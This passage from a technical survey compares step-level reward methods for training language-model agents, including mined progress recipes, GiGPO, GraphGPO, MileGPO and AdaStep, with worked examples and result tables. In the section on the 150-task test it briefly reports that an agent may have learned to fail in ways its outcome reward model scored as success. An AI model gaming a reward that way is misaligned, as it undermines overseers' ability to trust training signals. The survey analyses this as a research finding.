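Waiting gets a reduced score because it is usually filler, but it still counts for something because an agent sometimes has to wait for a page to load. The program then fills in a table of best scores. If L(i, j) is the best total for the first i actions of one attempt and the first j of the other,

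$$L(i,j) = \max\{\,L(i-1,j-1) + f(a_i,b_j),\; L(i-1,j),\; L(i,j-1)\,\}$$

The similarity of two attempts is their soft LCS length divided by the length of the shorter attempt. For each task, the program groups successful attempts so that every pair in a group has a similarity above 0.6. It then extracts each group's common subsequence as a *recipe*. A task with two quite different solutions can therefore have two recipes, whereas Align-RUDDER assumes a single strategy.

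Suppose two successful attempts at the bookmark task are "search, open, scroll, bookmark" and "menu, search, open, bookmark", with identical search terms. Their longest common subsequence, "search, open, bookmark", has three steps and each attempt has four, so the similarity is 0.75. That puts the attempts in one group, and the three shared steps become the recipe.

The program compares a failed attempt, such as "search, scroll, open, scroll", with every recipe for the task and picks the one with the highest *completion ratio*, the share of the recipe that the attempt matches. For this attempt, the ratio is 2/3. The matched steps are the attempt's key steps, and each gets a progress label equal to its position in the recipe divided by the recipe's length. Other steps keep the label of the last key step before them. Each step's reward is the progress gained at that step.

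| Step of the failed attempt | Position in the recipe | Progress label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Scroll | none | 1/3 | 0 |
| Open | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Scroll | none | 2/3 | 0 |

The labels are better than the simplest alternative, assuming that a successful attempt advances evenly. In "search, open, scroll, bookmark", even spacing would give the scroll credit for a quarter of the task, while the recipe gives it none.

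Recipes exist only for tasks that already have successful attempts, so the team used the labels to train a model that predicts progress on other tasks. The model consists of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and a small network that turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. Its input is the goal, the actions so far and the current screen. During reinforcement learning, each step's reward is the change in predicted progress.

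These rewards resemble potential-based shaping but lack its guarantee, because they are undiscounted differences, although training used a discount of 0.9, and because a failed attempt keeps the reward for any progress it made. The attempt in the table finishes with a total of 2/3, whereas Align-RUDDER would have subtracted all of it at the end.

### Where a recipe can go wrong

The most serious weakness is that the labelling rule can give a failed attempt a progress label of 1. Suppose one successful attempt is "search, open, press the bookmark icon" and another is "search, open, open the menu, choose bookmark". They share two steps and the shorter has three, so their similarity is 0.67 and they end up in the same group. Their recipe is "search, open", which leaves out bookmarking because the two attempts did it differently. An attempt that opens the article and then does nothing useful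 matches this whole recipe, and it gets a label of 1 because the rule has no lower cap for failed attempts.

A smaller problem is that, in groups of three or more attempts, the program can miss a step they all share. Finding the exact common subsequence of many sequences takes too much computation, so the program compares the first two, compares the result with the third, and so on. Suppose two shopping attempts choose size and colour in opposite orders. Their common subsequence can include either choice, but not both. If the program keeps size and a third attempt chooses only colour, the recipe includes neither, even though all three attempts chose colour.

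The training data also contain fewer independent successes than the total suggests. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, collected 7,725 attempts, which the researchers expanded to 10,438. They made extra successes by adding or removing steps that had no effect, such as scrolling down and back up, and extra failures by pairing an attempt with the wrong instruction or generating random actions. Each extra success shares nearly all its steps with the original, including accidental ones, so it adds little evidence about what the task requires. For tasks where exploration had found no success, the researchers produced one by hand. The step labels therefore depend partly on human solutions, although nobody labelled individual steps.

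(One detail of the trained model is more encouraging. Mined labels never go down within an attempt. Yet in one of the team's case studies, the predicted progress fell when the agent went back after a search and recovered when it returned. Presumably the model had learned that the screen it saw after going back usually belongs to an earlier stage of the task.)

### The test on 150 tasks

The WikiHow environment awards its own milestones during a task, so the team could train one progress model on mined labels and another on milestone labels, with the same architecture and training. They compared both with an outcome model trained only on whether attempts succeeded. All three trained agents started from the same Qwen2.5-7B, which had been fine-tuned on successful attempts and solved 56.00% of the 150 test tasks.

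| Reward model | Agent's success rate | Failures accepted as successes, as a share of all attempts | Average error in progress at key steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 58.67% | 22.00% | 0.171 |
| Progress model, mined labels | 59.33% | 7.33% | 0.126 |
| Progress model, environment milestones | 62.00% | 1.33% | 0.036 |

The success rates correspond to 88 tasks for the outcome model, 89 for the mined labels and 93 for the milestones. The sampling error on each rate is about four percentage points, so even the five-task gap between the outcome model and the milestones could easily be chance. GUI-R1, an agent which learned without a reward model by matching its actions to those in successful attempts, solved 87.

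The reward models differ much more in how accurately they classify attempts as successes or failures, but each model seems to have been tested on attempts by the agent trained with it. In each row, the successes that the model identified and those it missed add up exactly to that agent's success rate. The outcome model classified 33 of its agent's 62 failures as successes, the model with mined labels 11 of 61, and the model with milestones 2 of 57. The outcome model may have done poorly partly because its agent had learned to fail in ways that the model classified as success. Testing each model on its own agent's attempts is arguably more relevant to training, but it doesn't show how the three models would compare on the same attempts.

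The thumbs-down error shows how an accepted failure can affect training. On tasks that required some action within an article, the fine-tuned agent solved 43 of 51 before reinforcement learning. Training with the outcome model reduced this to 40 and training with mined labels to 42, while training with milestones raised it to 45. The team traced the new failures to wrong actions of this kind, which both the outcome model and the model with mined labels sometimes scored highly. The matching rule distinguishes clicks on different buttons, so with a complete recipe such an attempt would have scored below 1. Either some recipes had lost their last step, or the trained model did not reliably tell these clicks apart.

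The two progress models differ only in where their labels came from, so the gap between their results shows how much worse mined labels are than milestone labels. Mined labels achieved about 70% of the milest labels' improvement over the outcome model on accepted failures, a third on key-step error, and a fifth on solved tasks. The key-step test favours the milestone model, though, because the team derived the test's correct answers from the same milestones that supplied that model's labels. The experiment supports training a judge on progress and shows that mining can supply rough labels for it, but provides hardly any evidence that mined labels produce a better agent.

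The other results mostly concern progress rewards in general. Rewarding progress over the last three steps instead of the last one cut success to 54.00%. Training for about 50% longer raised success from 62.00% to 67.33%. Both experiments used the milestone version, and the team did not report a longer run with mined labels. Compared with the other agents, the largest drop in failures was in useless repetition, as one would expect when scrolling brings no reward. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, asked to reason and then estimate progress, had a key-step error of 0.177 and took 8.5 seconds per call, while the trained models took 0.05 seconds.

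### Shared steps and necessary steps

A recipe records the steps that successful attempts have in common, but the mining algorithm cannot check whether the task requires them. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Success Leaves Detours*, give an example from a text game. An agent goes south, goes north, asks a technician, searches a desk, takes a code and opens a gate. Going south and back was unnecessary, but if the agent tends to begin that way, successful attempts will share it.

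Their method, Trace, tests what each action depends on. For an action a and a fact f that may hold beforehand, it computes

$$\text{Nec}(f,a) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid a, f) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid a, \text{not } f)$$

where success means that the action itself worked. If the gate opened in nine of ten tries with the code and in none of five without it, the score for having the code is 0.9. Trace then works backwards from the open gate. Opening it required the code, so the program keeps the step that obtained the code, then the step that made this possible, and so on. Going south and north produced nothing that a later step needed, so both drop out.

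The score needs attempts both with and without the code. If an agent never approaches the gate without the code, there is nothing to compare, and Trace leaves the relationship unspecified. Chen and colleagues also point out that the score measures an association and doesn't prove necessity. They give the resulting procedures to a frozen agent as memory and train nothing, so their gains over other memory systems, which average 30.0% on their main measure, provide little evidence about rewards. But a procedure of this kind could replace a ProgRM recipe directly and would avoid some of the accidental steps.

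Failures also help show which habits go with success. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied 120 attempts by three software-repair agents. They sorted the actions into eight categories, such as exploring files, generating a fix and running tests, and counted every sequence of four consecutive actions (a 4-gram). Successful attempts mixed fixes with exploring, explaining and testing, while failed ones often repeated the same kind of action, such as proposing fix after fix without testing any.

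Bouzenia and Pradel do not turn these patterns into rewards, and they warn that the patterns are associations. One of the agents, RepairAgent, averaged 22 turns when it succeeded and 40, its maximum, when it failed. An agent stuck on a hard bug has more time to repeat itself, so the repetition may result from the failure rather than cause it. Rewarding an agent for alternating fixes with tests could simply teach it to run pointless tests. The sample is also small, with only about ten successes per agent.

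David, Mulian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, compare successful and failed runs to find instructions that an agent's prompt lacks. Before changing the prompt, they check on held-out runs whether the features they found distinguish successes from failures. If the features do badly, they leave that part of the prompt alone. Reward mining could use a similar test to reject recipes that fit failed attempts as well as they fit successful ones.

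InversePRM, Choudhury's method that learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's own, builds a comparison into the reward itself. Its classifier works on the difference between the scores of consecutive steps,

$$Q(s,a) - \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where a′ is what the current agent would do in the next state. Training pushes this difference up on the expert's steps and down on those of the current agent and its earlier versions. The agent then learns to choose actions with high Q, and the cycle repeats.

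Mining and the classifier treat shared steps differently. If the expert and the agent both begin every errand with the right search, mining rewards the search as a key step, while the classifier cannot tell the expert's search from the agent's and scores them about the same. The classifier's rewards depend mainly on what the agent still does differently, so it may also penalise an alternative route that works, just because the expert never took it.

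InversePRM has stronger results in training than ProgRM, though on different tasks. A model that only imitated the 10,000 expert demonstrations reached 63.4% on ALFWorld. One round of InversePRM reached 82.8%, and a second round came close to the expert's 91.0%. Choudhury's other method, which learns from outcomes, reached 73.9% after its first round, even with 70,000 attempts. Much of the advantage presumably comes from the demonstrations, which show the agent good actions it would otherwise have to discover. A team without a capable expert has to rely on the agent's own successful attempts instead.

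### Matching failures to a successful attempt

Some later methods keep the idea of key steps but find or use them differently. *CORE* (2026) gives a language model an attempt and its goal. The model picks out the steps that advanced the task and writes a short program to check for each one. This requires only one attempt, but the key steps now depend on the model's judgment instead of agreement among successful attempts.

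*RoboGPT-R1* (2025) compares a robot's plan with a reference plan and uses the normalised length of their LCS directly as the accuracy reward for GRPO. This is more lenient than counting matches position by position. If the reference is "search, open, bookmark" and the attempt is "menu, search, open, bookmark", the extra first step shifts the others so that no positions match, but the LCS still includes all three reference steps. The method gives the whole plan a single score, so it grades failures more finely but doesn't show how much each step contributed.

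The most direct evidence that matching can improve an agent comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*. Their method, SCPO, needs neither a recipe nor a trained progress model. When a group contains both successes and failures, it takes the longest successful attempt as the reference. A ready-made text-matching model compares each step of a failed attempt, including what the agent saw, with each step of the reference. If the similarity M exceeds a threshold, the failed step can earn a credit of

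$$\frac{M-\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

where λ is a fixed baseline. Each position in the reference pays at most once, and after a position has paid, the earlier ones close. An agent therefore can't collect credit over and over by revisiting the same page.

Xu and colleagues added these credits to GiGPO (described in the next section), a method by Feng and colleagues that compares actions taken from the same state. The credits change only the comparison between steps, not the part of the advantage that covers the whole attempt, so a failed attempt is still treated as a failure.

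| Model size and environment | GiGPO | GiGPO with SCPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 86.7% | 93.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 72.8% | 77.5% |

The matching added about 10% to the time per training step. With the smaller model, the largest gains came on tasks where GiGPO succeeded less often, such as moving two objects, where success rose from 76.4% to 90.9%. A failed attempt at such a task has often moved one object correctly, so more of its steps deserve credit. These gains are much larger than the gain on ProgRM's single task. The evidence for them is weaker because Xu and colleagues took the GiGPO figures from the original publication instead of rerunning the method, though they kept its settings.

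It is less clear that SCPO works by finding the necessary steps. Its reference is one whole successful attempt, including any detours. If the reference is "search, open, scroll, bookmark", the failed attempt from the earlier example can earn credit for scrolling through the article, which the recipe left out. If SCPO worked by rewarding necessary steps, the shortest successful attempt should make the best reference, since it has the fewest detours. But on ALFWorld the shortest reference gave 91.7% success and the longest gave 93.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a short reference concentrates the reward on one efficient path and discourages exploration. SCPO may instead help mainly by punishing failed attempts less for reasonable behaviour, more of which is covered by a longer reference. The difference could also be noise, since each variant had only three runs and the main result had a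 standard deviation of 4.1 points. Noise could also explain why success fell to 90.1% without the rule that each position in the reference gives credit only once.

Similarity of wording is also a crude test of whether two steps do the same thing. It works in ALFWorld and WebShop, where progress shows up as a new location, object or page. In preliminary experiments on mathematics and code, Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement, probably because the matching model can barely distinguish a correct line from a subtly wrong one. When every attempt in a group fails, SCPO has no reference and changes nothing. Xu and colleagues propose keeping past successes, but this wouldn't help with a task the agent has never solved.

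## Comparing attempts at the same task state by state

Two attempts at a task often pass through exactly the same state. In WebShop, for example, identical searches lead to identical results pages, which a program can match by comparing their text. If the agent then acts differently in each attempt, the outcomes are evidence about which action was better. GRPO training already samples eight attempts per task, so this evidence requires no further interaction with the environment.

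For example, eight attempts to buy a blue waterproof jacket in size M might all reach the same results page. Five open jacket A, which fits the description. Four of those choose size M and buy it, while the fifth buys size L. Two others open jacket B, which is too expensive, and the last goes to the next page and runs out of time. Half the attempts succeed, so GRPO gives every step of a successful attempt an advantage of +1 and every step of a failed one −1.

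### Grouping steps by state

GiGPO, the method of Feng and colleagues on which SCPO builds, keeps this advantage for the whole attempt and adds a second one for each step. A program files every step in the group under the state in which the agent took it, and computes the step's discounted return

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

With a single reward at the end and γ = 0.95, a step's return is the final reward reduced by 5% for each remaining step. The program then subtracts the mean return of all steps taken from the same state and, in the standard version, divides by their standard deviation. The total advantage is the sum of the two parts.

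Ignoring the discount, the five returns from jacket A's page are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.4, so choosing size M gets a step advantage of +0.5 and choosing size L gets −2. Adding the advantage of the whole attempt changes these to +1.5 and −3, so choosing size L, the actual mistake, now has the largest penalty in the group.

The comparison works less well at the results page, because all eight attempts pass through it once and the comparison only reproduces GRPO's numbers. Opening jacket A receives +1 in the four successful attempts and −1 in the fifth, which brings the fifth attempt's total for that click to −2 even though the click was good. GiGPO locates mistakes best at states that only some of the attempts reach.

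When an attempt returns to a state, the discount helps distinguish the actions it took there. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that opens the wrong item, goes back to the results, opens the right one and buys it. Both clicks come from the same page and precede a success, but the wrong click is further from the reward and so has a lower return. A click on "next page" in a failed attempt has a return of zero, so the three actions are correctly ranked with the right click first, the wrong click second and "next page" last.

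Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO beats GRPO by more than 12 percentage points in ALFWorld and more than 9 in WebShop, with less than 0.002% extra time. A state that occurs only once gives a step advantage of zero, so GiGPO is equivalent to GRPO in an environment where states never recur.

Two agents on the same page may also be working from different information, because the agents in these experiments see their two most recent steps as well as the current page. Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization (HGPO) therefore takes the preceding steps into account when it groups states, and combines the comparisons from broader and narrower groups. The steps in narrower groups have more similar histories, but there are fewer of them to compare. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with HGPO succeeded on 93.2% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared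 with 89.1% for GiGPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, HGPO's success rate on WebShop was only 43.4%, compared with 64.6% for GiGPO.

### Joining attempts into one graph

GiGPO still scores each step by the outcome of the attempt it belongs to. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early ALFWorld training, about 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress towards the goal, while about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not. The paper's method, GraphGPO, scores steps without regard to which attempt they came from. It merges all the attempts at a task into one graph, with a node for each distinct state and an arrow for each observed action, then finds the shortest path from each state to a successful end.

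If d(s′) is that distance from the state an action leads to, and c is the cost of the action (1 in all the experiments), the step reward is

$$R^G(s,a,s') = r_{\text{succ}}\,\omega^{\,d(s') + c(s,a)}$$

where $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success and ω, between 0 and 1, makes distant states worth less. The program standardises these rewards among the actions that leave the same state and again adds the advantage of the whole attempt.

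Jacket A's page is two steps from success, choosing size M and then buying. Opening it therefore earns the same step reward in all five attempts, including the one that later chose the wrong size. No observed path leads from jacket B to success. Treating its distance as infinite would reduce the reward to zero, so the program uses the longest finite distance in the graph plus one. This milder penalty leaves more room for exploration. A step into a loop or detour also earns less than a step along the direct route, because it leads to a state further from the goal.

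Cheng and colleagues trained all three methods with the same settings. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make it unsolvable.

| Environment and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 77.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 83.3% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 71.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
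| WebShop, 7 billion | 75.0% | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| Sokoban, 3 billion, with images | 67.1% | 76.9% | 87.0% |

The graph helps most in Sokoban, where dead ends matter most. Training on step advantages alone, without the whole-attempt advantage, lowered Sokoban success by 4 points for GraphGPO and 14 for GiGPO. The graph computations took about 0.13 seconds per update, compared with 217 seconds for sampling the attempts.

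In another experiment, the team discarded groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and sampled again up to ten times. With resampling, the smaller model trained with GiGPO reached 96.4% in ALFWorld and 81.3% in WebShop, better than GraphGPO without resampling. GraphGPO also improved, to 98.4% and 85.7%. Resampling requires extra attempts, but it improved GiGPO more than switching to GraphGPO did.

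### Best case or average

GraphGPO scores a state by the length of the shortest path from it to success, which doesn't measure how likely success is. If the quickest success takes two steps from each of two pages, GraphGPO scores the pages equally, even when four of five attempts that reach the first page succeed and only one of five that reach the second does. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that such ties were common early in GraphGPO training. In both ALFWorld and WebShop, about 74% of all steps started from a state that several attempts shared, so there were many actions to compare. But the distance to success gave the same credit to 54.4% of pairs of actions from the same state in ALFWorld, and to 72.7% in WebShop.

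The obvious alternative is to average over what happened after each state. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, arrive at it through hindsight credit assignment, an idea that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019. Hindsight credit compares how often the agent takes an action in attempts that succeed, h(a | s, success), with how often it takes the action overall, q(a | s). Estimating h usually requires a second model or another pass through the agent's own model. Bayes' rule makes that unnecessary:

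$$\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{q(a\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

Here Φ(s) is the chance of success from state s. The last equality assumes that an action always leads to the same next state and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. In the jacket example, the agent opened jacket A in all four successful attempts and in five of the eight attempts overall, so the ratio is 1 / 0.625 = 1.6. Dividing the success rate after opening jacket A (4 of 5) by the overall success rate (4 of 8) gives the same result, 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio as the step reward.

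To estimate Φ, the program sets successful ends to 1 and failed ends to 0, and repeatedly applies

$$\hat\Phi(s) = \bar\gamma \sum_a \hat q(a\mid s)\,\hat\Phi(s')$$

where q̂ is the observed frequency of each action and γ̄ = 0.95 makes longer routes worth slightly less. This settles on a single solution even if the graph contains loops. The program then standardises the rewards among actions from the same state, at which point Φ(s) cancels, since it is the same for all of them. So for all its hindsight derivation, the method ranks actions by the estimated chance of success in the next state, which is an ordinary value estimate.

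Zhu and colleagues tested averaging directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with versions of the formula that gave more and more weight to the best continuation, and changed nothing else.

| How the method combines continuations | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.7% |
| Moderate emphasis on the best | 95.3% |
| Strong emphasis on the best | 91.8% |
| Best continuation only | 90.1% |
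| GraphGPO | 91.0% |

The version that uses only the best continuation ranks actions as GraphGPO does, and it performed about as well. Averaging is therefore a convincing explanation for the gain in ALFWorld. It helped far less in WebShop, where GraphHCA and GraphGPO both reached 81.3% with the smaller model, and 82.4% and 82.0%, respectively, with a 7-billion-parameter one. This is odd, because ties are more common in WebShop and averaging should break many of them. On Sokoban, GraphHCA reached 84.0% and GraphGPO 81.6%.

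Zhu and colleagues also varied the weight of the two parts of the advantage in ALFWorld. The whole-attempt part alone, which is GRPO, gave 71.1%, and the step part alone gave 92.5%, so comparing states matters more than comparing whole attempts, at least in this environment.

### Milestones and traps

Qian and colleagues keep GraphGPO's distance credit and add rewards for reaching promising states along the way. Unlike ProgRM's recipes, which record the order of shared actions, their method scores each state separately and uses the failed attempts too. Any state that a successful attempt visited before the end is a candidate milestone. Its score depends mainly on two numbers:

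- **Lift** is the success rate among attempts that visited the state, minus the success rate of the whole group. Negative values count as zero.
- **Coverage** is the share of successful attempts that visited the state.

In the jacket example, the success rate of the whole group is 0.5.

| State | Visited by | Successful visitors | Success rate | Lift | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket A's page | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
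| Results page | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Every successful attempt visited both pages, so their coverage is the same. Lift can distinguish the pages because it also takes the failed attempts into account, as McGovern and Barto's diverse density did.

MileGPO's initial score does not take full advantage of this. It adds lift and coverage with equal weight, plus a smaller term for how many arrows connect the state to others. Without that last term, jacket A's page scores 1.3 and the results page still scores 1.0. A page that a single successful attempt happened to visit would score 0.75, from a lift of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.25. MileGPO therefore relies heavily on two later corrections.

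A trap is a state that only failed attempts visited, and that either at least two attempts reached or one kept returning to. Its score combines the amount by which its failure rate exceeds the group's with a smaller term for revisits. Two attempts reached Jacket B's page and both failed, so its failure rate is 1. The group's rate is 0.5, so the page scores 0.5.

The method then works in three stages.

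1. **Discovery.** Every milestone and trap gets the same weight. A state's closeness to a milestone is 1 at the milestone itself, 0.2 one step away and 0.04 two steps away. A step earns credit if it brings the agent closer to a milestone and loses credit, at a quarter of the rate, if it brings the agent closer to a trap. Moving away from a milestone costs nothing, so the method lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge.
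2. **Reliability weights.** The scores replace the equal weights, so a well-supported milestone is worth more than a doubtful one.
3. **Local evidence.** The program checks whether the step into a milestone shortened the distance to success, and whether it did better than the other actions that agents tried from the same state.

For jacket A's page, the second check compares the 80% success rate after opening it with the 0% rate after each alternative, opening jacket B or clicking "next page", which gives a margin of 0.8. The results page gets no such bonus because all eight attempts reached it by the same search, so there is no alternative to compare. Each score is multiplied by one plus the evidence from both checks. If choosing the size and buying are the only steps left after opening the jacket, the score for jacket A's page rises from 1.3 to about 3.5, and the score for the results page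 rises from 1.0 to about 1.7. The results page's score therefore falls from 77% to 48% of the score for jacket A's page.

Qian and colleagues retrained GiGPO and GraphGPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and settings, then removed the last two stages one after the other. The seen ALFWorld tasks resemble the training tasks, while the unseen ones have new configurations.

| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop success | WebShop score |
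|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 92.1% | 90.2% | 76.2% | 89.8 |
| GraphGPO | 95.3% | 91.5% | 74.8% | 88.2 |
| Discovery only | 95.3% | 89.7% | 73.8% | 87.4 |
| Discovery and reliability weights | 95.9% | 90.9% | 77.2% | 87.9 |
| All three stages (MileGPO) | 96.3% | 94.6% | 78.6% | 90.3 |

The third row matters most for anyone who wants to mine milestones. Rewarding the agent for approaching states that successful attempts visit matched GraphGPO on seen tasks and did slightly worse on unseen tasks and in WebShop. Reliability weights helped in WebShop, but on unseen ALFWorld tasks only the full method beat GraphGPO. Candidate milestones are easy to find, and the useful part of MileGPO seems to be its check on whether they are real.

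The differences are small, though. The unseen test has 134 tasks, so MileGPO's lead of 3.1 points over GraphGPO is about four tasks, and the deficit of discovery alone is two or three. Qian and colleagues trained each method once and repeated only the test, so their error margins don't include variation between training runs. They also used different settings for the two environments. The milestone correction is a fifth as strong in ALFWorld as in WebShop. A milestone without local progress is dropped in ALFWorld but may keep half its score or more in WebShop.

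Another analysis by the team shows how hard it is to tell whether a correction is right. They collected 569 pairs of WebShop actions. The two actions in each pair started from the same state and received equal credit from GraphGPO, but one attempt succeeded and the other failed. Milestones with equal weights ranked the successful attempt's action higher in 17.0% of pairs, and reliability weights raised this to 26.5%. The test assumes that the successful attempt's action was better.

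This looks doubtful in the pair that the researchers print in full. The task was to buy a shirt for under $40. The successful agent included that limit in its search, while the other searched for shirts between $40 and $50. Reliability weights favoured the successful agent's search, which Qian and colleagues count as a correction. But both searches brought up the same shirt at $16.99, and both agents opened it and chose the right colour and size. The successful agent also selected the youth fit, while the other bought the shirt without doing so. The wrong price range apparently did no harm, so GraphGPO was probably more accurate in rating the two searches equally.

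### Credit that depends on later steps

The same problem affects GiGPO more severely, because each step's return comes from a single continuation. Wang and colleagues give an example from WebShop in which two agents on the same product page correctly choose the three-meat flavour. One finishes in 8 steps, while the other goes on to look at more products and finishes in 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click an advantage of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. In an ALFWorld example, the task is to cool a pot and put it on the stove. Several agents wash the pot, which doesn't help, but one of them succeeds anyway, and GiGPO gives its washing step an advantage of 4.13.

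AdaStep, their method, reduces the weight of the step advantage where returns vary for reasons unrelated to the action. It looks for the weight w that brings the estimated advantage closest, on average, to the true one. If the returns from a state are independent samples, the best weight is

$$w^*(s) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s)} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_a[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s)}$$

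The numerator of the first fraction measures how much the expected return differs between actions, and the denominator measures how much returns vary in total. Suppose one action led to returns of 0.9 and 0.5, and another led to returns of 0 both times. The total variance is 0.1425 and the average variance within an action is 0.02, so the weight is 0.86. If both actions had the same average return, the weight would be zero and the step would keep only the advantage of its whole attempt.

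With these weights, the correct click in the snack example gets 1.07 and 0.35 instead of 3.33 and −1.51. The score for the useless washing drops from 4.13 to 0.86, which is still positive because the attempt as a whole succeeded.

The estimate needs at least two different actions from a state and at least two returns for each action. Many states in a group of eight attempts don't meet that condition, and AdaStep then gives the step advantage full weight. This worked best even though these states have the least evidence, so a noisy comparison was apparently better than none. In WebShop, success was 82.4% with full weight, 80.1% with zero weight, and 77.0% with the average weight from other states. In ALFWorld, the figures were 97.6%, 92.2% and 96.1%.

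Even where the condition holds, the formula tends to overestimate the weight when samples are small. If the choice between two actions makes no difference and the agent has tried each twice, the true weight is zero. But a variance computed from two returns is on average half the true variance, and one computed from all four is three quarters of it, so the estimated weight will be around 1 − (1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3.

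AdaStep beat GiGPO with all three models and in all three environments that Wang and colleagues tried. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 89.1% to 93.3% on unseen ALFWorld tasks and from 77.6% to 82.4% in WebShop. HGPO did about as well on the unseen ALFWorld tasks, at 93.2%. The largest gain, 9.4 points, came with the smallest model on eight simple tasks from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school experiments. AdaStep's extra computation took about 1% as long as GiGPO's advantage calculation.

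AdaStep reduces the influence of a misleading outcome, while SCPO gives a failed step positive credit if it resembles a step in a successful attempt. SCPO can match steps across states that differ in wording. Xu and colleagues add the credit to the step's return, and GiGPO then subtracts the mean return for that state. By this formula, a step in a state that occurs only once loses its credit, because its return is the mean. The credit therefore affects training only when the same state occurs more than once.

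The order in which SCPO assigns credit also matters, because after each match, earlier positions in the successful attempt can no longer be matched. Going through the failed attempt from beginning to end gave 90.4% success in ALFWorld, compared with 93.7% for the order Xu and colleagues chose. They explain that early steps are mostly routine navigation, so matching them uses up positions without distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. All their ALFWorld results are for seen tasks.

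### Comparing results across papers

Most of these gains are smaller than the differences between laboratories' results for the same method. GiGPO's success rate on WebShop with Qwen2.5-1.5B was 65.0% in the original publication. Cheng and colleagues got 73.8%, Zhu and colleagues got 74.2%, and Qian and colleagues, who trained for twice as long and allowed 30 steps per attempt instead of 15, got 76.2%. GraphGPO's success rate ranged from 74.8% to 81.3%, and it was lower than GiGPO's in the runs by Qian and colleagues.

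This matters most for SCPO, whose 74.8% on WebShop is well above GiGPO's original figure but about the same as the later GiGPO figures. SCPO kept the original settings, so the later runs are not a fair comparison either.

Another limitation of ALFWorld is that little room for improvement remains. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GLM-5.2, a large general model, solved 95.1% of the unseen tasks with only a prompt. It succeeded on just 23.5% of WebShop tasks, so WebShop is the more informative test of whether training in the environment helps.

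### Is this Monte Carlo estimation by another name?

GiGPO still uses Monte Carlo estimation in the statistical sense, because it averages returns that are each one random sample of what happens after a step. The methods in this section avoid only the compute-heavy restarts.

The drawback is that their samples are small and uneven. Restarting the environment makes it possible to draw eight or sixteen continuations from every step, whereas a group of eight attempts may visit one state eight times and the next only once. In the jacket example, all four successful attempts were among the five that visited jacket A's page. That makes the page look like a clear milestone, but the same split would occur about 7% of the time if visiting the page had nothing to do with success (4 of the 56 ways to choose five attempts from eight). A long task has dozens of states, so some will probably look like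 milestones by chance.

An action's advantage already averages over whatever the agent does next, and restarts sample those later actions too, so the influence of later actions is a less serious objection than it sounds. A single continuation gives a poor estimate of that average, but more samples improve it. Wang and colleagues compared step advantages from AdaStep and GiGPO with estimates from held-out returns in 3,666 groups of WebShop steps, and AdaStep's mean squared error was about a third lower. The held-out estimates also came from small samples, so the comparison shows that AdaStep agrees better with other attempts but cannot establish the true advantages.

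Merging attempts into a graph makes better use of the same data, because every attempt that reaches a state contributes to that state's estimate, whichever route it took. *Back to the Definition* (2026) criticises GraphGPO's distance reward as a heuristic and instead uses the graph to estimate advantages by their standard definition. It proves that these estimates approach the true advantages as the graph becomes more complete, and reports better results than GraphGPO on several benchmarks. The proof gives this kind of credit a sound theoretical basis, although eight attempts leave most graphs far from complete.

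More data will not help if the program merges states that only look the same. In the pot example, the text that identifies the state lists the food in the sink but not whether the pot is already cold. If one agent arrives with a cold pot and succeeds, the graph contains a short path from the sink to success. An agent with a warm pot arrives at the same node and appears just as close to the goal, so the graph gives it no reason to use the fridge. The step limit causes a similar error, since an agent that reaches a page on its last step cannot succeed from there, even if agents that reached it with more steps left did. Zhu and colleagues assume in their derivation that neither case occurs, and note that the estimate from the graph mixes visits with different histories and different numbers of steps left.

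## Computing step rewards from a model's own probabilities

Comparing attempts state by state fails when states rarely recur, as in a negotiation or a customer-service chat. Step scores can instead come from the model's own probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to everything it might write. If training on outcomes makes some actions more likely and others less likely, the change in each action's probability can serve as its score, with no need to match anything across attempts.

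The calculation uses two models that start out identical. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays as it is. The other, $\pi_\phi$, trains as an outcome reward model whose score for an attempt τ is

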